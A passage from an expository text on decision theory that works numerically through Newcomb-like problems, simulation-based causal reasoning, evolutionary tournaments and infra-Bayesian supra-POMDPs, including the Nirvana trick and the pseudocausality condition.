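His next case is an *impersonal Newcomb problem*, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every one empty. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 percent and consider the two equally likely. Someone who takes one box, and who sees herself as typical, should then give a full box the probability

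(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is $800,000 and that of two-boxing is $201,000. But everyone's box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against one-boxing in this case.

The impersonal case is a strong objection to EDT but a weaker one to ranking policies. One person's policy has almost no effect on what most of the population would do. If a map treats the other participants as independent, it gives her the same box contents under either policy, so two-boxing is both the best policy and the best act. (A map that treats them as copies of her would favour one-boxing, which raises the same dispute as the two students' robots.) Two-boxing is also the best policy when the predictor goes by height and place of birth, since no change of policy would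 alter either. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes a similar point about a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. A causal reasoner who chose a policy at any later time would still choose two-boxing. Neal's realistic cases therefore test the claim that the best policy determines the rational act only if the predictor's categories depend on the policy itself.

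### When the chooser may be the simulation

Neal thinks that accuracy close to 100 percent would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. He also assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and could not tell itself apart from the original. A participant who knows how the predictor works must then allow that she may be the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. With even odds between the two, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

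0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends one-boxing. The simulation must care what happens to the original, since it will never spend the money itself. Neal considers this natural in a being that cannot tell which of the two it is. A simulation that cared only about its own fate would have no reason to help, and CDT would go back to recommending both boxes. Neal also accepts that such uncertainty may break his own conditions, in which case a genuine Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible.

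The same argument would apply to counterfactual mugging if the predictor, after heads, simulated the agent in a world where the coin had landed tails. An agent asked for $100 would then have a 50% chance of being the simulated one. The causal expected value of paying would be $4,950, which is also the average payoff of the policy of paying.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. Their agent has a policy that gives each action a probability, and certain parts of the world, called *dependants*, respond to it. A *dependence function* F takes the agent's policy and returns a policy for each dependant. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, for example, a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time fills the opaque box with probability

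F(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

Always one-boxing is the best policy here and earns $750,000 on average, against $251,000 for always two-boxing. To reach one-boxing by causal reasoning, Cooper and colleagues imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random, with even odds. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent then has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. One view keeps heads and tails equally likely and splits the probability of tails evenly between the original and the simulation, which gives 1/4. Another weights heads and tails by how many choosers each would produce, which gives 1/3. One-boxing is better by $249,250 on the first view and by $332,667 on the second.

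Other dependence functions need more simulations. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a woman called Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, who takes a drug that erases her memory and has to choose twice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, the twin cooperates each time with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

This is exactly what would happen if the twin ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. There are six simulations, three for each of the two choices, so with the real Dorothea there are seven choosers. By the counting rule, Dorothea should assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

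An exact model of this kind exists only when F is a polynomial of a certain form. For any other continuous F, Cooper and colleagues show that a series of simulation models can approximate the true problem as closely as desired. If F also has a well-defined slope everywhere, they can use F directly to assign the agent's beliefs about which chooser it is, and they prove that the best policy is then always among those that CDT approves.

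CDT may also approve worse policies. In Bell and colleagues' game, two players do best if both choose *a* but still earn something if both choose *b*. An agent that is sure its copy will choose *b* has a causal reason to choose *b* too, whichever copy it is. The result therefore shows only that causal reasoning is compatible with the best policy.

For some discontinuous dependence functions, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation make the best policy acceptable under CDT. The proofs also assume that the dependants' actions are separate random draws once their policies are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. Their version of CDT works badly for agents that cannot randomize, so the theorems do not carry over directly to an agent with only deterministic policies.

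The two papers disagree about predictors who don't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does, even a forecast in the predictor's mind. Neal sees no second chooser in a table of categories, so he applies CDT as usual and takes both boxes. If Cooper and colleagues are right, causal reasoners can one-box much more often, but they must take seriously the possibility that they are a prediction.

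### What an evolving population rewards

Another way to settle the question is to let decision theories compete. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulates an evolving population to measure how FDT fares in direct competition with other theories. In FDT, the agent imagines changing the output of its decision function. Topper argues that since all the theories are meant to maximize expected utility, people should adopt whichever does so most effectively.

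Success in a population depends on what the environment rewards. Suppose agents leave offspring in proportion to their winnings. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxers leave on average 90 times as many offspring as two-boxers, and two-boxing soon disappears. Defenders of two-boxing already agree that this predictor enriches one-boxers, so the result adds nothing to the argument.

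In the impersonal problem, the same rule of selection favours two-boxers. If 80 percent of the population starts as one-boxers, everyone's box is full, and two-boxers gain 0.1 percent on one-boxers each generation. After about 1,400 generations, two-boxers are the majority. The predictor then leaves every box empty, so the one-boxers win nothing and leave no offspring. Selection has cut everyone's winnings from at least $1,000,000 to $1,000. It would be odd to conclude that one-boxing was rational until then and irrational afterwards.

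The way a simulation pairs its agents can also decide the winner. In Neal's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two embezzlers can cooperate by sending the other $1,000,000 or defect by taking $1,000 for herself. If the pairs come at random from one large population, defectors do better by $1,000 on average. If there are instead two groups of equal size, one with 90 percent cooperators and the other with 10 percent, and everyone is paired within her own group, cooperators average $820,000 and defectors $181,000, although defectors are still $1,000 ahead within each group. Which act a tournament favours therefore depends on how it pairs the agents, and neither result shows what an embezzler should do when she cannot choose her group.

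### The act or the policy

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on every payoff and probability in Newcomb's problem. They can also agree that someone who has the chance before the prediction should sign a contract to take one box, as Everitt and colleagues' causal agent did. They disagree only about which act is rational once the predictor has filled the boxes. The two-boxer judges the act by what it will add to a situation that already exists. The one-boxer who ranks policies judges the rule that produces the act by how the whole situation would have turned out under a different rule. One-boxing does better by the second standard because the rule influences the prediction, while the later act does not.

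Each side's calculation depends on its view of what decision theory should evaluate, so the calculation alone can't settle the dispute. The two-boxer has to explain why an agent facing the boxes should reconsider a rule that was worth adopting, and the one-boxer has to explain why the agent should stick to that rule when breaking it would pay $1,000 more.

The disagreement matters less to someone who designs an agent. Writing a program before the predictor reads it is an act that causally affects what the predictor does. A designer who follows CDT will therefore write a program that takes one box, and can still maintain that the program leaves $1,000 behind for no good reason.

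## Writing the predicted policy into the state of the world

The map ν describes a world with a predictor, but an ordinary learner cannot use it as a hypothesis. The learner's hypotheses must predict the next observation from the history and the latest action, while ν also depends on the agent's whole policy. Infra-Bayesianism solves this by storing a policy in the hidden state of the world. The hypothesis leaves open which policy is stored, and treats any action that disagrees with the stored policy as a contradiction. The agent then judges each of its own policies by the worst case. In Newcomb's problem and many others, the worst case is that the stored policy matches the agent's own, so the agent ranks policies as it would using ν.

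### Sets of distributions

In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an interval, such as every probability from 0.3 to 0.45. Suppose the agent knows only that the vending machine's left button gives a snack with a probability in this interval, and that the right button gives one with probability 0.35. If the loss is 1 without a snack and 0 with one, the expected loss is between 0.55 and 0.7 for the left button and exactly 0.65 for the right. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.7 and 0.65, and presses right. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the interval would give the left button a 0.375 chance of producing a snack and press left.

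Kosoy's other example shows why the agent does not average the members. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The set contains every distribution for which this is true, so it makes no predictions about the odd-numbered bits. Averaging the distributions would produce a single one that makes definite predictions about those bits, even though they might follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute.

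adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, explains the worst-case rule as the only way to get a meaningful guarantee without probabilities for the members. The agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis, however. It can hold several hypotheses, give them ordinary prior weights and average their worst cases.

It makes sense to leave the predictor's forecast open in this way, because an agent that could work out the forecast could do the opposite. The agent and the predictor therefore cannot both predict each other perfectly, so Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of a world too complex for the agent to describe in full.

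The worst-case rule also lets the agent's policy make a difference. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that the policy determines which member of the set is worst, even though no member depends on the policy. They call whatever picks the worst member "Murphy". Suppose a hypothesis has two members, one in which only the left column of the vending machine is stocked and one in which only the right column is. For an agent that presses left, the worst member is the one with an empty left column, as if an attendant had read the agent's program and stocked the machine against it. The rule by itself therefore models a hostile predictor, and the theory needs a way to exclude wrong forecasts in order to model an accurate one.

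### Missing probability

The theory does this with distributions that may add up to less than 1. Such a distribution θ gives each outcome *x* a number θ(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the *missing probability* is whatever the total lacks:

missing probability = 1 − sum over *x* of θ(*x*)

It represents the chance that the story has contradicted itself. The expected loss is the usual sum,

expected loss = sum over *x* of θ(*x*) · L(*x*)

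where L(*x*) is the loss from outcome *x*, between 0 and 1. For example, let one outcome have probability 0.6 and loss 0.5, and another have probability 0.1 and loss 1. The remaining 0.3 is missing. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. A Bayesian who had ruled out the missing part would divide by 0.7 to make the probabilities add up to 1 again, and would get about 0.57. Infra-Bayesianism leaves out this step, so missing probability has the same effect as an outcome with a loss of 0, the best on the scale.

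The full theory uses sets of these distributions, called *supracontributions*. Each set includes its limit points, all weighted averages of its members, and everything that results from lowering a member's probabilities. These additions cannot raise the largest expected loss in the set, which is the number the agent uses. One extreme is the set of all such distributions, which allows anything to happen. The other extreme is the set whose only member gives every outcome probability 0, which represents a contradiction and has an expected loss of 0.

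### The supra-POMDP

In a Markov decision process, the agent knows the current state, but in a *partially observable* one (POMDP), it sees only an observation that depends on the state. A *supra-POMDP* replaces the POMDP's single distribution over starting states with a supracontribution, and does the same for the distribution over next states for each state and action.

To turn ν into a supra-POMDP, let each state be a pair consisting of a policy π̂ and the observations so far. The hat distinguishes this stored policy from π, the policy the agent actually follows. The agent sees the latest observation but never sees π̂. The process works as follows:

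1. At the start there are no observations, and π̂ may be any deterministic policy. The set of starting distributions contains every way of spreading probability over the policies.
2. If the agent takes the action that π̂ prescribes, ν(π̂, observations so far) gives the distribution of the next observation. The state adds this observation to its record and keeps the same π̂.
3. If the agent takes any other action, the next state has probability 0 everywhere, so all the probability on that branch goes missing.
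4. At the end of the episode, the process returns to the start, and π̂ may again be any policy.

Each step depends only on the current state and the latest action. Choosing one element from each set gives a model that predicts observations from the history and the latest action, as a standard environment does, except that its probabilities may sum to less than one. The actual policy π is never an input, so a learner can use the whole collection of these models as a hypothesis.

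For a single episode, the loss that the agent assigns to π is

max over π̂ of [ sum over *h* of ν_π̂(*h*) · L(*h*) ]

where *h* runs over the complete histories whose actions agree with both π and π̂, and ν_π̂(*h*) is the probability of *h* under ν for an agent with policy π̂. When π̂ and π are the same, no probability goes missing, and the sum is the ordinary expected loss of π under ν. The agent therefore never underestimates the loss of a policy. It overestimates the loss only if some other π̂ gives a larger sum, even after losing the histories in which the two policies disagree.

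The same construction also handles a fallible predictor. The state stores the policy that the predictor examined, and ν includes the chance of a wrong forecast. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a one-boxer finds the box empty in 1 percent of cases, without contradiction. However, the construction does not shrink ν, because it needs a starting state for every deterministic policy.

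### Newcomb's problem as a state graph

With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has two starting states, one for each policy. Two arrows lead out of each state, one for each action. The loss is 0 for winning $1,000,000 and 1 for winning $1,000.

| Stored policy | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 |
| Two-box | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 |

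Two of the four arrows lead to a payment and then back to the start for the next round, while the other two lead nowhere. The largest loss is 0 in the one-boxing column and 1 in the two-boxing column, so the agent takes one box. Spreading the starting probability over both states doesn't change this. If the stored policy is "one-box" with probability *q*, a two-boxer loses 1 − *q* on average, which is largest when *q* is 0.

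This result depends on the contradictions. Suppose the two contradictory cells had their usual payoffs, $0 for a one-boxer with an empty box and $1,001,000 for a two-boxer with a full one. The worst case would then be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes.

The graph is an ordinary hypothesis, so the agent can also be uncertain about it. Suppose the agent gives the graph weight *w* and gives the remaining weight to a world without a predictor, where the box is full half the time. One-boxing is then worth *w* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *w*) × $500,000, and two-boxing is worth *w* × $1,000 + (1 − *w*) × $501,000. One-boxing is better when *w* exceeds 0.001.

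In some problems, the agent contradicts the stored policy only after the predictor has affected what the agent sees. In the vending machine problem, for example, an attendant reads the agent's program, and the chance of a first snack is 0.8 for an agent that would press left again after a failure and 0.1 for one that would switch. Suppose that only this first snack matters and that missing it gives a loss of 1. If the agent would press left again but the stored policy would switch, the agent gets the snack with probability 0.1 and loses nothing. With probability 0.9 it misses the snack, presses left again and contradicts the stored policy, which removes the loss. The expected loss is therefore 0, compared with 0.2 when the stored policy is correct, so the correct policy is the worst case. For an agent that would switch, the correct stored policy is also the worst case, with an expected loss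 of 0.9. The supra-POMDP therefore gives both agents the right value.

### XOR blackmail

In these examples the agent agrees with EDT. *XOR blackmail*, a domestic version of the scandal that threatened the share-trading agent, separates the two. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent's house has termites with probability 1 percent, and they would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and who can predict the agent perfectly, considers sending a letter. It claims that exactly one of the following is true:

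- There are no termites, and the agent will pay the blackmailer $1,000.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter if and only if this claim is true. An agent that would pay therefore gets the letter when there are no termites, which is 99 percent of the time, and an agent that would refuse gets it only when there are termites. The average losses are:

paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

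refusing: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The risk of termites is the same for both policies. The payer merely adds an average of $990 in blackmail payments.

As in the scandal case, EDT pays and CDT refuses. EDT pays because, given the letter, paying implies a loss of $1,000 and refusing implies a loss of $1,000,000.

The supra-POMDP again has two possible stored policies, "pay" and "refuse". Its states also record whether a letter has arrived. Without a letter the agent has nothing to decide, so either action agrees with the stored policy. Only the agent's response to a letter can produce a contradiction. This gives four cases:

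| Agent's policy | Stored policy | If a letter arrives | If no letter arrives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 99%: loses $1,000 | 1%: loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Pay | Refuse | 1%: contradiction | 99%: loses nothing | $0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 1%: loses $1,000,000 | 99%: loses nothing | $10,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | 99%: contradiction | 1%: loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A payer's worst case is that the stored policy is correct, which gives an average loss of $10,990. If the stored policy were "refuse", the letter would come only if there were termites. The payer would then contradict the stored policy by paying, which would remove the only large loss in that case.

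For a refuser, both stored policies give an expected loss of $10,000. If the stored policy is "pay", 99 percent of the probability is lost because the agent receives the letter and refuses to pay, contradicting the stored policy. In the remaining 1 percent, there are termites and no letter, so no contradiction can arise. This case contributes the same expected loss as it does under the correct stored policy, so the tie does no harm. The agent compares an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and refuses.

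The method thus gives both policies the values they have under ν.

### The Nirvana trick

The original version of this idea, the *Nirvana trick* from 2020, used rewards instead of missing probability. Diffractor and Vanessa take an environment that depends on the agent's policy and make one copy for each possible policy, with that policy written into it. Each copy responds only to the agent's actions. If the agent acts differently from the policy written into the copy, it enters "Nirvana", a state of very high or infinite reward. Because that reward is so high, the worst case is a copy in which this doesn't happen.

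On AXRP, Kosoy defended the assumption of infinite reward by saying that it conflicts with nothing the agent could observe. If the predictor is always right, the agent never sees a wrong forecast, so its experience cannot show what would follow one. She described the reward as an ad hoc idea at first, and the host, Daniel Filan, agreed that it seemed like a hack. Kosoy and Appel later found a way to derive it. They let a transition lead to an empty set of distributions, which represents something impossible. The minimum utility over an empty set is infinite by convention. On a scale that stops at 1, the same convention gives 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0. In a later comment on the 2020 post, one of the developers says that the trick now follows directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

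Diffractor and Vanessa define Nirvana either as infinite reward or as a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step from then on. They consider the second definition more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it handles a smaller class of decision problems. Missing probability is close to the second definition. One difference is that it removes the whole history from the calculation, including any losses from before the contradiction.

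Counterfactual mugging shows how much the size of the reward can matter. The agent gets $10,000 after heads if it would pay $100 after tails. Since $10,000 is the best outcome, each unit of missing probability counts as $10,000. With a fair coin, an agent that pays expects $4,950 if the stored policy is correct. If the stored policy is "refuse", it gets nothing after heads, and after tails it contradicts the stored policy by paying:

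0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

The correct stored policy is the worst case by only $50. Now suppose the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. Paying is really worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $8,990, but if the stored policy is "refuse", the calculation gives

0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000

so the agent values the policy of paying at only $1,000. That still beats refusing, which is worth nothing. But if the agent could walk away beforehand with $2,000, it would do so and give up a policy worth more than four times as much. Infinite reward prevents this mistake, because even a 10 percent chance of it is worth more than any sum of money. The worst case is then the correct stored policy, and the agent stays and pays.

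In the infinite version, if there were a policy for which every member of a hypothesis gave some chance of Nirvana, the agent would ignore everything else and pursue a reward that never comes. The theory therefore requires that for every policy, some member of the hypothesis gives no chance of Nirvana. The supra-POMDP built from ν has the corresponding property automatically, because π̂ can always equal π, and then no contradiction can occur.

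adamShimi values the trick because it turns a confusing problem, in which the world responds to the policy, into one with ordinary environments. The translation also works in the other direction: removing the outcomes that lead to Nirvana recovers a hypothesis that depends on the policy. In general, both the trick and the missing-probability version need the agent to have some chance of showing that a wrong forecast is wrong, a requirement made precise by the condition called pseudocausality.

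### Why the stored policy has to be deterministic

Diffractor and Vanessa restrict the agent to deterministic policies for two reasons. First, allowing stochastic policies means implicitly assuming that the agent has a source of random bits that the rest of the world cannot observe, or affect except through the agent's actions, which is an odd assumption about an agent that is part of the world. Second, they say that the Nirvana trick with infinite reward does not work with stochastic policies. They do not derive this in the post, but the way contradictions arise suggests an argument for it.

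If the stored policy is "one-box", a single act of two-boxing contradicts it. But if the stored policy is "one-box with probability 0.9", neither action contradicts it, because two-boxing is unlikely but still possible. An action can contradict a stochastic policy only if the policy assigns that action a probability of zero.

This is enough to reverse the result in Newcomb's problem. Take the predictor from Bell and colleagues' version, who fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing, but keep the original sums of money. Let the agent one-box with probability *p*, and let the stored policy do so with probability *p̂*. For any *p̂* strictly between 0 and 1, nothing the agent does produces a contradiction, and its average payoff is

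*p̂* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

The worst case makes *p̂* as small as possible. The stored policy "never one-box" might be contradicted, but policies that one-box one time in a million or a billion never are, and under them the box is almost always empty. The first term shrinks towards zero, leaving (1 − *p*) × $1,000. The agent does best by setting *p* to 0, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The hypothesis no longer connects the agent's policy to the forecast, and the agent reasons as it would under CDT.

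Repeating the game would not produce a contradiction either. If an agent one-boxes 100 times in a row, the stored policy "one-box with probability 0.5" becomes extremely implausible, since it would produce that streak with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. But that probability is still above zero, so the rule for contradictions never applies.

One possible repair is to remove probability gradually. If the stored policy gives an action probability 0.9, the branch where the agent takes that action could keep 90 percent of its probability. But this would also penalise correct forecasts. If the agent and the stored policy both toss a fair coin, half of the probability goes missing whichever way the agent's coin lands, although the forecast is as accurate as possible. With infinite reward the repair fails completely, because a correct forecast of any agent that randomises would sometimes lead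 to Nirvana. Its value would be infinite, and the agent could no longer tell good policies from bad ones.

The number of stochastic policies causes a further problem. Newcomb's problem has two deterministic policies and thus two starting states. It has one stochastic policy for every number from 0 to 1, so the starting states form a continuum, and some stored policies are as close as one likes to "never one-box" without being open to refutation. Rounding every probability to a whole percentage makes the list finite, but it doesn't restore one-boxing. Consider the stored policy "one-box with probability 0.01". Under it, the agent's payoff is $10,000 plus (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so the agent wants to two-box as often as possible. It only needs to one-box often enough to make the stored policy "never one-box" unattractive to the worst case. A probability of 1 percent is sufficient, because missing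 probability counts as the best payoff, $1,001,000:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent's worst case is then $10,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. It settles on one-boxing 1 percent of the time, although always one-boxing would earn it $1,000,000.

Aryal and colleagues let their agent use stochastic policies by giving up the stored policy altogether. Their program compares a finite list of candidate policies, some of which randomize, and feeds each one directly into the hypothesis. A predictor with accuracy α then forecasts one-boxing with probability

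*p* × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

where *p* comes from the policy under evaluation. The forecast is correct, or wrong by a known amount, because the program calculates it from the policy itself, so it needs no contradictions. The price is that the hypothesis once again takes the policy as an input, like ν, and someone must supply the rule that connects the two. In their Newcomb experiments the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and has nothing to learn. The supra-POMDP keeps the form of hypothesis that an ordinary learner can use, but it relies on single actions to expose a wrong forecast, and they can do so reliably only if the forecast names a definite action.

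## Where the method fails: transparent boxes and predictions that are never tested

In the supra-POMDP, a wrong forecast stops mattering only when the agent reaches a situation where it acts differently from the stored policy. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent always reaches such a situation, because there is only one situation. If both boxes are transparent, however, a wrong forecast can keep the agent from reaching the only situation where its action could show that the forecast was wrong, and the agent may then lose the million dollars.

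### The box that stays empty

In this version of the problem, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor is perfect, and it fills the second box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A deterministic policy now has two entries, one for an empty box and one for a full box, so there are four policies. The map ν gives them the following outcomes:

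| If the box is empty | If the box is full | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Empty box | $0 |
| Take both | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 |

Both policies that one-box on a full box are optimal. What they do with an empty box makes no difference, because an agent that follows either policy never sees one.

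The supra-POMDP ranks the policies differently. Let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. In the next table, each policy's label gives its choice when the box is empty, then its choice when the box is full, so "one/both" means one-boxing if the box is empty and two-boxing if it is full. The stored policies "one/one" and "both/one" share a column because each leads to a full box and then to one-boxing.

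| Agent's policy | Stored: one/one or both/one | Stored: one/both | Stored: both/both | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | $1,000,000, loss 0 | $0, loss 1 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 1 |
| One/both | Contradiction, loss 0 | $0, loss 1 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 1 |
| Both/one | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both/both | Contradiction, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 0.999 | 0.999 |

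The third row shows the failure. The agent would one-box on seeing a full box, but the stored policy would take both, so the box is empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as the stored policy prescribes for an empty box, and gets $1,000. No contradiction occurs and no probability is lost, so the agent values "both/one" at only $1,000, although it actually earns $1,000,000.

That leaves "both/one" tied with "both/both", and even a little weight on another hypothesis can make the agent choose "both/both". Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis weight *w* and gives the remaining weight to a world without a predictor, where the box is full half the time. The two policies do equally well under the first hypothesis, but in the other world, taking both boxes when the second is full earns an extra $1,000 half the time. "Both/both" is then better by (1 − *w*) × $500, however close *w* is to 1. When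 the box was opaque, a weight of just over 0.001 on the predictor was enough to make the agent one-box.

An infinite reward for contradictions does not help, because the agent never reaches a contradiction. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory, works through the problem with infinite rewards and finds the same tie. It explains that the Nirvana trick makes the stored policy match the agent's policy only for events that actually occur. Diffractor and Vanessa say that infra-Bayesianism "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT", but in this case it does not fully implement UDT, which one-boxes on a full box.

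### When the forecast concerns an empty box

A small change to the predictor's rule removes the problem. Suppose the predictor leaves the second box empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is now "one/both". An agent that follows it would take only the second box if that box were empty, so the predictor fills it. The agent then takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. "One/one" earns $1,000,000, and the two policies that take both boxes when the second is empty earn $1,000.

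The supra-POMDP gives all four policies their correct values. The forecast that could hurt a "one/both" agent is that it would take both boxes when it sees that one is empty. That forecast leaves the box empty, but the agent then takes only the empty box, which contradicts the forecast. In the worst case, therefore, the stored policy is correct.

In both versions, the best policy includes an act that looks foolish by the time the agent would perform it. Under the second rule, the agent must be prepared to give up $1,000 in front of an empty box, which keeps the box from being empty. Under the first rule, it must be prepared to give up $1,000 in front of a full box, which allows the box to be full. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that the agent would take the $1,000. Under the second rule, the agent then faces an empty box and can correct the forecast by leaving the $1,000. Under the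 first rule, it can't correct the forecast, because the forecast is about what it would do in front of a full box and it is shown an empty one.

### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates the two versions is *pseudocausality*. Let C_π be the set of complete histories in which every action agrees with the policy π, whatever the observations. Let supp(ν_π) be the set of complete histories that have a probability above zero for an agent that follows π. A Newcomb-like problem ν satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π:

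if supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_π*, then π is also optimal

In words, if an agent following π always does what the best policy, π*, would do in the situations it encounters, then π is as good as π*.

To see why the supra-POMDP needs this condition, suppose a worse policy π breaks it and an agent follows π* while the stored policy is π. Every history that can occur agrees with both policies, so no probability is lost. The agent must then count the full expected loss of π as a possible result of following π*, so π* looks at least as bad as π.

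The problem with the full-box rule has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- For "one/one", the worse policy is "one/both". Its only history is "empty box, take one, get nothing", which agrees with "one/one".
- For "both/one", the worse policy is "both/both". Its only history is "empty box, take both, get $1,000", which agrees with "both/one".

With the empty-box rule, the only optimal policy is "one/both". The policy "one/one" takes only one box when both are full, and the other two policies take both boxes when the second is empty. "One/both" would do neither, so the problem passes.

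The problems that the supra-POMDP solved earlier also pass. In the opaque problem, a two-boxer takes both boxes, which a one-boxer would not do. In XOR blackmail, an agent that pays does so 99 percent of the time, whereas the best policy refuses. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses does so whenever the coin lands tails, when the best policy would pay.

*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* states the condition more loosely: the environment must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Taken literally, this would also exclude the problem with the empty-box rule, since a "one/both" agent's payoff depends on what it would do if it saw the empty box, which it never does. The formal condition is more permissive because it covers only the situations that arise under the worse policy.

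Suppose the agent faces the same problem many times and discounts each later episode by a factor γ. If ν satisfies pseudocausality, then by a theorem, the lowest loss that any policy can achieve in the supra-POMDP converges to the lowest loss under ν as γ approaches 1. Policies that become optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit also become optimal for ν.

The reason is that repeated wrong forecasts leave the worst case with little probability. If the agent follows π* and the stored policy is worse, pseudocausality guarantees some chance of a contradiction in that episode. There are finitely many policies, so this chance is at least some fixed δ > 0. Each harmful forecast therefore removes at least a share δ of the remaining probability. The worst case can include only a limited number of such forecasts before almost no probability remains, and over a long enough run they hardly affect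 the average.

### A predictor that sometimes fills the box anyway

The theorem suggests a way to rescue the full-box rule, which is to make the predictor slightly unreliable. Suppose it still fills the box for every agent that would one-box on seeing it full, but also fills it with probability 0.1 for an agent that would take both. Under ν, one-boxing on a full box still earns $1,000,000, while always taking both earns an average of

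0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

The problem now satisfies pseudocausality, because an agent that would take both boxes if it saw that one was full sometimes gets the chance to.

This does not help in a single episode. A "both/one" agent whose stored policy is "both/both" finds the box empty with probability 0.9 and gets $1,000. With probability 0.1 the box is full, and the agent contradicts the stored policy by taking only one box. That missing probability counts as the best payoff, $1,001,000, so the agent values its policy at $101,000. Always taking both has the same value, so the two policies are still tied.

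Over several episodes the tie breaks. The false forecast loses a tenth of its remaining probability each time, because a contradiction ends the whole history. If the forecast is wrong in every episode, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the probability remains after two episodes and about 0.35 after ten. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts the stored policy "both/both", so its value does not improve. The values per episode are:

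| Episodes | Probability left if every forecast is wrong | Worst case for "both/one" | Worst case for "both/both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| 2 | 0.81 | $191,000 | $101,000 |
| 10 | 0.35 | $652,000 | $101,000 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | $966,000 | $101,000 |

In the last row, the worst case is that nine of the hundred forecasts are wrong. It is no longer that all of them are wrong, because almost none of the probability would then remain. The worst case never includes more than nine wrong forecasts, however long the run is. From about 9,000 episodes on, it includes none, and the value of "both/one" is the true $1,000,000.

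The same effect corrects the undervaluation in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. In a single episode, the agent valued the policy of paying at $1,000 instead of $8,990. Over many episodes, the stored policy "refuse" lasts only while the coin keeps landing heads.

The agent needs more episodes as the predictor improves. If the box is full by mistake only once in a thousand times, the agent needs roughly a hundred times as many episodes to come equally close to the true value. If the agent knows only that the error rate is between zero and 1 percent, and it puts all these rates into one hypothesis, it is no better off than before, because the worst case is an error rate of zero and the box stays empty. It can avoid this by treating different error rates as separate hypotheses with their own prior weights.

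With infinite rewards, the repair works even in one episode, because any chance of a contradiction outweighs every sum of money. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* gives an example with prizes of $100 and $1 and a predictor that errs in both directions with probability ε. If the stored policy is "one/one" and the agent follows "both/one", the box is usually full and the two policies agree. With probability ε the box is empty and the agent contradicts the stored policy by taking both, so the expected value is

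(1 − ε) × 100 + ε × ∞ = ∞

Every mismatch between the two policies has infinite value in this example, so the worst case is always a correct forecast. The best policy is then "both/one" for error rates up to 1 percent.

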